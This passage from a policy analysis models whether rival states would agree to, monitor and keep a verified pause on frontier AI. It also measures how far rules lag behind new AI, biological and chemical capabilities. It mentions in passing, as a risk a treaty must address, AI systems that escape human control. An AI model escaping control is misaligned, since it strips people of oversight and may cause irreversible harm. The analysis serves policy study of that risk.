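C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1,

where q is its chance of losing if neither side races, and B is the advantage in speed it would get by racing alone. Take two equally matched states, a winner who takes everything (W = 1) and the moderate uncertainty that Roussel and colleagues use in one of their examples, which makes B 0.75. Each will match the other's pause if C is at least 0.76, meaning that a catastrophe is about three-quarters as bad as winning is good. Each will pause even against a racing rival only if C is above 2.16. Between those values they have a trust problem.

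Suppose one state is far enough ahead to have a 73 per cent chance of winning. Once C passes 0.70, it will pause whatever its rival does, but the laggard will join only if C passes 1.57. Between those values, the leader pauses alone and the laggard takes the risk of trying to overtake it. A lead therefore makes the leader more willing to pause and the laggard less willing.

The 15 per cent risk comes from surveys of AI researchers, of whom between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. These are opinions about an event that has never happened. In the model, the figure sets both the danger of racing and the speed that racing gains. Lowering it to 5 per cent raises the threshold for equally matched states only from 0.76 to 1.21, because racing also gains less speed. If only the danger falls to 5 per cent and the speed gain stays the same, the threshold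 rises to about 4.3. The case for pausing therefore depends heavily on how much speed a state gains for a given loss of safety, which nobody has measured.

The assumption that a pause carries no risk is also optimistic. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent even if governments carry out Plan A. He still prefers the plan because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

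The model treats each country as a single player with one set of interests. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that holding American presidential elections every four years may reward short-term choices, and they expect that adding more countries would leave less room for a pause. They also argue that governments increasingly see the danger, citing the Bletchley summit, the new safety institutes and President Biden's executive order. The later revocation of that order makes the trend look less steady.

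### The shrinking response window

Roussel and colleagues have the two states choose only once, so their model cannot show how long a pause would last. Gan, an economist, studies that question by modelling a leader and a follower six months behind.

The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion (picking up what the leader has already worked out). Diffusion closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month and at first accounts for 81 per cent of the follower's progress. If the leader stops, the follower has less left to copy as it gets closer, and its own research is slow, so it needs 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag.

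If both countries pause, the gap stays the same, but both keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. Quadrupling it only doubles the pace of research, so each country's research capacity doubles every year. A follower that breaks the agreement later in the pause has the same capability but more computing power. The time it needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two. The leader has the same amount of time to respond, if it can restart its own programme immediately.

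Whether the window is long enough depends on what each country stands to gain. In Gan's example, a mutual pause is worth 2.5 to each country and an open race is worth 1.0. A country that secretly breaks the pause gets 3.2 if it succeeds and 1.0 if its rival catches it in time and restarts. If p is the chance of being caught in time, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2p on average. Pausing is at least as good once p reaches 32 per cent, so monitoring can deter cheating even when it would still succeed about two times in three.

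A shorter window requires more monitoring to keep p that high. If inspectors detect a breakout at an average rate of m times a month, their chance of detecting it within w months is 1 − e^(−mw), which reaches 32 per cent when mw is 0.383. Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27m. Neither will accept a reduction larger than the 1.5 it gains by pausing instead of racing, so m cannot exceed 1.5/27, or 0.0556. The shortest workable window is therefore 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months.

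| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (m) | Value of pausing, after monitoring costs | Better than racing (1.00)? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 | No |

The window falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but both countries would rather race than pay for the inspections.

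Better terms can postpone that date. If the agreement also commits the follower to as much safety research as the leader does, the pause becomes safer and more valuable, and cooperation lasts until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8. That is the latest date the example allows, because Gan's pause lasts 36 months and a breakout begun later would not succeed before the scheduled restart. Doubling the cost of monitoring rules out an agreement from the start. A leader that needs two months to restart can rely on the agreement only until month 10.9.

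Closely matched rivals have less time. A follower that is six months behind, has as much computing power as the leader, and relies only on its own research catches up in 4.4 months. In that case, no agreement is possible at the original monitoring cost, but one could begin at half that cost.

### How much weight the dates can bear

These dates are not forecasts, since Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration and says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The finding that the window shrinks is more robust, because it follows from growing computing power and appears in every version that has a window.

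The example also assumes that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival overtakes the paused frontier. Yet in Gan's own simulation, a leader that stays paused for all 36 months while the follower cheats still reaches the final level of capability first.

Plan A may be closer to another of Gan's cases, in which the rivals are equal, because it calls for other companies and countries to catch up before the pause. A secret programme must then open a lead instead of closing one. If a lead worth 12 months of full-speed progress is decisive, the agreement lasts until month 12.4, far short of the five years intended for Plan A's pause. If six months' worth is enough, the agreement cannot start.

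Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses and leaves out the harm that transparency does to a country's security. If each country puts the harm from what inspectors learn about it at 0.5, the gain from pausing falls from 1.5 to 1.0, the shortest workable window rises to 10.3 months, and the agreement fails before month six. If the harm is above about 0.64, there is no agreement. Designs like Cankaya's, which keep secrets on site, could therefore matter as much as inspections that use fewer resources.

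The model may be too pessimistic about small secret projects. It assumes that a cheating party's computing power keeps growing, but a project limited to chips hidden before the deal could not grow much if inspectors controlled the supply of new chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculates that a country that hid 1.5 per cent of its computing power would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The growing danger is that a government seizes its own audited data centres. Inspectors would notice at once, but the government would have far more computing power than a secret project would.

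### How a pause would end

Governments are unlikely to accept a pause without knowing how they could get out of it. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) reviews earlier arms and environmental treaties and finds that none specified what would show that the treaty had achieved its purpose. They mostly covered early withdrawal by a state.

Finke recommends a cap on the computing power used for training, with a first term of five years. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. These would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A member could also withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took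 about four months, so Finke chose this notice period to let members respond if an outsider began to build one.

A good condition for ending the pause is hard to find. A fixed date lets companies prepare to race as soon as it arrives. If the pause ends only after a period without AI accidents, anyone who wants it to continue has a reason to cause an accident. A panel of experts might judge the danger better, but governments may disagree with it about which dangers matter or how much risk to accept.

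The outcome if nobody agrees is just as important. Plan A would let the pause continue indefinitely if researchers had not learned to make AI safe. Under Finke's terms, a government that wanted to resume could apparently end the pause by rejecting every proposed condition and then refusing an extension, much as a single objection can block a rule in the talks on autonomous weapons.

Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and argues that the size of this lead affects which terms each side wants. If the leading side is worried about AI, it could accept conditions that track the danger closely when its lead is larger, even if they are harder to verify, but would need conditions that both sides can check easily when its lead is smaller.

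The lead also makes it hard to decide what to freeze. Pausing both countries at the same level, as in Plan A, would erase the lead, while a pause like the one in Gan's main example would preserve it. The two countries could compromise by letting China catch up part of the way, but they would then have to measure capability precisely enough to know when China had reached the agreed point.

### The case against a pause

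Critics most often object that a pause would help China. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which warned that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China" and pointed to a Chinese company's plan to spend more than $53 billion on the way to superintelligence. This is a good argument against a long pause by one country, but Plan A would bind both the United States and China. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He thinks Chinese progress depends so much on American progress that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones. Regulating first would become riskier as China came to rely more on its own research.

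Others object to losing the benefits of AI, such as new medicines and faster growth. Semafor reports that people who want to speed AI up also reject the idea that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity. Kokotajlo replies that life under Plan A would still change faster than at any time in history, with the economy roughly doubling every year and only 8 per cent of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that most economists don't expect anything like this. If they are right, a pause would sacrifice fewer benefits than its critics fear, but there would also be much less reason for one.

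A pause that fails could be worse than none. Tom Davidson, a critic of Plan A, compares the computing power that would build up during it to "dry tinder", because companies could quickly switch it to research if the deal broke down. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* adds that a badly run pause could use up the leader's advantage and the public's willingness to try again, though it still concludes that even a simple slowdown would probably be better than nothing. Destroying the new data centres would remove the accumulated computing power, but governments would have to give up enormously valuable property just as they stopped trusting each other. Limiting the number of chips from the start seems safer, and Kokotajlo considers that version competitive with his own.

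Some people fear AI more than Kokotajlo does and want a permanent halt. *A short summary of AI 2040* argues that a permanent halt would almost certainly collapse within years or decades, and that a longer halt gives secret projects more time to succeed. The history of arms control supports the prediction of collapse. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026, three years after Russia suspended its participation.

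Finally, tracking chips could lead to intrusive surveillance. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that the rules would cover specialised chips costing around $40,000, so nobody would need a licence for a phone or a laptop. But chips and algorithms keep improving, and the same blog's account of Plan A accepts that a university's computers may one day be able to train a dangerous model. It also accepts that preventing this completely could require measures that look authoritarian.

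## How long the gap is between capability and rules

Governance lag is the time between the arrival of a capability and the date when binding duties covering it begin to apply. China had rules for public chatbots less than nine months after ChatGPT appeared, while the EU's duties on the models behind them began to apply after 32 months. Governments have gone more than fifty years without agreeing on inspections for biological weapons. All of these figures would change with different start or end dates.

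### Which dates to count

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The EU adopted its AI Act about 18 months later, and the Act entered into force 20 months after the release. Its duties on general-purpose models applied after 32 months, and the Commission could enforce them after 44. Defenders and critics of the EU can therefore cite lags that differ by more than a factor of two, depending on which date they choose. The duties applied 51 months after the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, but that proposal contained no duties on general-purpose models.

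For chemical weapons, the length of the gap varies more with the event chosen to mark its end. Armies first used poison gas on a large scale in 1915, and governments banned its use in war 10 years later, in 1925. The treaty against making and storing it entered into force in 1997, 82 years after that first use. The treaty's members first suspended a country's voting rights, Syria's, in 2021, after 106 years.

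In *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, a paper on robots, Liu (2026) gives a useful test for when a lag ends. A response counts if it changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal review or delivers funded help, but public statements and early consultations do not count. By this test, the summit declarations on AI have not ended the lag.

Liu also separates the time officials need to notice a change from the time they need to act on it. Western governments took about fifteen years to learn the scale of the Soviet germ weapons programme, and a faster treaty procedure would not have shortened that delay. Coverage also matters, because a government can respond quickly to the cases it sees and still miss most of the others.

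### The cases side by side

The table counts years from the event in the second column. For a step that had not happened by early December 2026, it gives the years elapsed by then and marks them "running".

| Rule | Clock starts | Talks or first draft | Text adopted | In force | Main duties apply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ozone treaty | Scientists' warning, June 1974 | 7.6 | 13.2 | 14.5 | 15.0 |
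| Chemical weapons treaty | Left out of the treaty of April 1972 | 7.9 | 20.4 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| Biological weapons inspections | Left out of the treaty of April 1972 | 22.7 | Running, 54.7 | Running | Running |
| DNA screening for US grantees | Synthetic poliovirus, July 2002 | 21.8 | 24.3 | In stages | 25.2 (due) |
| Autonomous weapons | Pentagon directive, November 2012 | 1.5 | Running, 14.0 | Running | Running |
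| Council of Europe AI treaty | Feasibility study, December 2020 | 1.3 | 3.4 | Running, 6.0 | Running |
| EU high-risk duties | Commission's proposal, April 2021 | 0 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 6.6 (due) |
| EU model duties | ChatGPT, November 2022 | Draft came earlier, without them | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| California's SB 53 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 1.2 (an earlier bill) | 2.8 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| China's generative AI rules | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
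| Limits on frontier AI between rival states | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 1.5 | Running, 4.0 | Running | Running |

The last row covers the AI summits, the American and Chinese talks and the proposed pause, none of which has produced a binding text.

The rows start from different kinds of events. A scientist's warning comes before most of the harm, while ChatGPT was already a product, so comparing the steps within a row is safer than ranking the totals. Averaging only the finished rows would also make rule-making look faster than it is, because the slowest cases have no total yet.

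More than four-fifths of the delay for the ozone and chemical weapons treaties came before governments adopted a text, while more than half of the delay for the EU's high-risk duties comes after adoption. American officials first tried to make DNA screening a condition of funding almost 22 years after the capability appeared. After more than 24 years, there is still no law covering every supplier.

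China was fastest because an agency could write the rules without a legislative vote or a rival's consent. But its rules mostly control what public chatbots write, so a short lag in the table does not mean the rules cover the most dangerous capabilities.

### Which obstacle appears where

Five obstacles recur in the cases. In the table below, "weakest link" means that one supplier or state outside a rule can undo much of its protection. "Main" marks what did most to block or weaken a rule, "part" marks a smaller contribution, and "solved" marks a problem that negotiators overcame. These ratings are judgments, and a specialist in a case might change a few of them.

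| Case | Verification | Veto | Relative gains | Weakest link | Domestic politics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biological weapons inspections | Main | Main | Part | Part | Part |
| Chemical weapons | Solved | Solved | – | – | Part |
| Ozone | – | – | – | Solved | – |
| DNA screening | Part | – | – | Main | Main |
| Autonomous weapons | Part | Main | Part | – | – |
| Council of Europe AI treaty | – | Part | – | – | Main |
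| AI summits | Part | – | Part | Part | Part |
| EU, American and Chinese AI laws | – | – | Part | Part | Main |
| American and Chinese talks | Main | – | Main | – | Part |
| Verified pause | Main | Part | Main | Part | Part |

The difficulty of verification and concern over relative gains are the main obstacles to rules that would limit a rival's power, while domestic politics is the main one for rules a government could adopt without its rivals, such as DNA screening. Better inspection technology would therefore help a pause on frontier AI but not a screening bill awaiting a vote.

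The veto's effect is harder to judge, because the chemical weapons talks also worked by consensus and still produced a treaty with inspectors. Consensus blocks a rule only when some state chooses to use its veto.

### AI progress during a delay

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests of AI models into a Capabilities Index. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. The scale is otherwise arbitrary, so only the difference between two scores is meaningful, according to Globaia, a website that charts the index. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering. The trend for models without this ability was 6 points a year.

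In 2026 the EU postponed its duties on stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, by 16 months. At 14 points a year, the index rises about 19 points in that time, which is nearly the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

Costs change even faster. Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year, which is roughly 30-fold over 16 months (13^(16/12)). If screening a large pile of job applications cost €3,000 on the old starting date, it would cost about €100 on the new one.

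The cost figure is probably more relevant to this delay than the index is. Employers don't need a frontier model to rank job applicants, but many more of them will be tempted to try it if a cheap model is available.

The 30-fold figure is an average over very different cases. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of achieving a given score falls 75-fold a year when the score is first reached, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. At the slower rate, the cost falls about 8-fold in 16 months. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. None of these figures includes the cost of staff who check the work.

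### Why the trend may not hold

The 14-point trend is based on 13 record-setting models released over 21 months. Someone who extended the older trend in mid-2024 would have forecast a rise of 8 points in 16 months, less than half the newer rate. The date of the change is also uncertain, since Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the acceleration in April 2024, before the first reasoning models came out.

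Epoch projected a score of 168 for mid-November 2026, with a 90 per cent range from 164.5 to 174.1. That range spans eight months of progress. Shortages of chips, electricity or money could slow the trend, while AI that does more of the research could speed it up. Epoch also recalculates old scores as it adds tests. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, for example, scored 154.0 in one set of data and 153.1 in a later one.

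More fundamentally, the index doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. A model might gain ten points by getting better at mathematics and be no more useful to a terrorist, or gain only two and cross an important threshold for danger.

### A measure for biotechnology

DNA sequencing, or reading the order of the letters in a DNA molecule, has the best record of falling prices in biotechnology. Roodman and Bye write that AI prices have fallen four times faster. They must be comparing exponential rates, because they also write that AI prices fell 54 times faster than electricity prices, and dividing AI's 13-fold annual fall by 54 would mean that electricity had become more expensive. Sequencing costs therefore fell by about 13^(1/4), or 1.9-fold, a year. At that rate, a 30-fold fall takes more than five years.

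Figures from the US National Human Genome Research Institute roughly agree. Sequencing a human genome cost about $95 million in 2001 and about $500 in 2022, an average fall of 1.8-fold a year. But costs dropped nearly a thousandfold between 2007 and 2011 and only about halved between 2016 and 2022. A forecast made in 2011 by extrapolating from the previous four years would have greatly overestimated the later fall.

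Sequencing is also the wrong activity for judging rules on synthetic DNA, because it reads DNA rather than making it. The price of made-to-order genes has fallen more slowly than the price of sequencing, from several dollars per letter of DNA in the early 2000s to under ten cents by the late 2010s. Neither price measures how hard it is to turn DNA into a working virus, which also takes skill. Biotechnology has no equivalent of Epoch's index, so it is easier to say how late the screening rules are than how much more dangerous the technology became in the meantime.

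### Collingridge's dilemma and the pacing problem

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, gave one explanation for late rules in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a government can easily change a technology but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, companies and customers depend on the technology and changing it is expensive. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes the first half of his argument as "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

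In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, Marchant (2011) argues that technology is accelerating while legislatures, regulators and courts are, if anything, slowing down. This mismatch, known as the pacing problem, leaves some problems under outdated rules and others under no rules at all. In one of his examples, Congress tied the deadlines in an American clean air law to a particular limit on ozone in city air, although the same law required regulators to update that limit (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*).

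Slow lawmaking, known as the pacing problem, and the difficulty of foreseeing which technologies will matter call for different solutions, though people often treat them as one problem. A legislature that could pass a law in a week would have solved the pacing problem, but it could still have left out general-purpose models, as the EU's 2021 draft did, because few people saw how important they would become. DNA screening is the opposite case, since Congress has known of the danger for years and still has not passed a law.

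Collingridge's dilemma does not always hold. Parson, a legal scholar, compares it with some forty years of experience in *Social Control of Technological Risks* and finds that control often lags and then catches up. For example, governments let millions of dirty cars onto the roads and cleaned them up later. He finds that a new technology is easier to control when it does harm in a familiar way, as when a new factory emits a known pollutant. Control is hardest where the harm works in a new way, depends on how people react, or comes from a technology that is difficult to define. He puts both AI and synthetic biology in the last group.

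Parson adds that catching up is good enough only if the damage is neither sudden nor irreversible. The ozone layer could still recover over decades even though the first limits took fifteen years to arrive, but a pandemic or an AI system that escapes control might not allow a second attempt.

### When a late rule does little harm

Rules adopted early can become outdated, as may already have happened to the EU's threshold for systemic risk, 10²⁵ training operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the computing power used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. If that pace held from mid-2024, when the EU adopted the threshold, the largest training runs would be about 32 times bigger by the end of 2026, and the threshold would cover many models far behind the frontier.

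The same threshold can also miss powerful models. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that the threshold ignores inference, the computing a model does when it answers a question. A developer can stay below the threshold by training a smaller model and letting it work longer on each answer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses training compute as its example of how a proxy for risk can fail.

Existing law may already cover the harm. European employers who used software to reject women were breaking discrimination law long before the AI Act, although a rejected applicant may struggle to prove it. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the AI Act has required companies since August 2026 to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, even though its high-risk duties were delayed. The ban on biological weapons already covers pathogens designed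 with AI.

Waiting can produce a better result. Suppose a rule written today would prevent half of a yearly harm, while one written in two years would prevent 90 per cent. Over T years the early rule prevents 0.5T years' worth of harm and the later one 0.9(T − 2), so waiting is better if the technology lasts more than 4.5 years. But if legislators can replace the early rule with the better one after two years, acting now is always better, because the early rule prevents an extra year's worth of harm during those two years. The case for waiting is therefore strongest where rules are hard to change.

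Some rules change without a new treaty. Members of the chemical weapons treaty added Novichok to its lists 27 months after the attack in Salisbury, and members of the ozone treaty can tighten its limits by vote.

### Remedies

Marchant's suggestions include periodic reviews, expiry dates, faster rule-making and broad principles in place of detailed rules. Collingridge also wanted decisions that were cheap to correct. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that writers cite his dilemma far more often than they use his answers to it, such as keeping several technical options open. Most of these remedies make an existing rule easier to change, so they would do less for the weapons talks, where governments have not adopted one.

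A review clause would have helped most with DNA screening. Reviewing the 2010 American guidance every two years would have given officials six chances before 2023 to add single-stranded DNA and benchtop DNA synthesizers. Reviews would not have made the guidance binding, however. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have held regular review conferences for decades without agreeing on inspections.

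**Delegated technical limits** would suit the EU's threshold for models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that governments must be able to update such thresholds readily. The AI Act already lets the Commission update its threshold but sets no formula or timetable. If the AI Office had to reset the threshold every year, and could also count compute used for inference, developers would find it harder to stay just below it. Parson accepts that such powers move decisions from elected politicians to experts and leave companies less sure of their rights.

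An automatic trigger might have shortened the EU's 16-month delay. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes safety requirements that tighten when capabilities surge, modelled on the extra capital banks must hold during a boom. Suppose the July 2026 amendment had started the high-risk duties in December 2027 or once Epoch's index had risen ten points, whichever came first. At 14 points a year, they would start around April 2027. But the technical standards might still not be ready, and a three-point revision to the index would shift the date by two or three months.

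Negotiators could have put an **expiry date** on the inspections that the United States rejected in 2001, by offering a five-year trial that would end unless members renewed it. The trial would have tested the American claim that inspections would catch nobody. It would not have answered the other American objection, that inspectors could learn secrets, because they would still know those secrets after the trial ended. If renewal had required consensus, any one member could also have ended the inspections by refusing to renew them.
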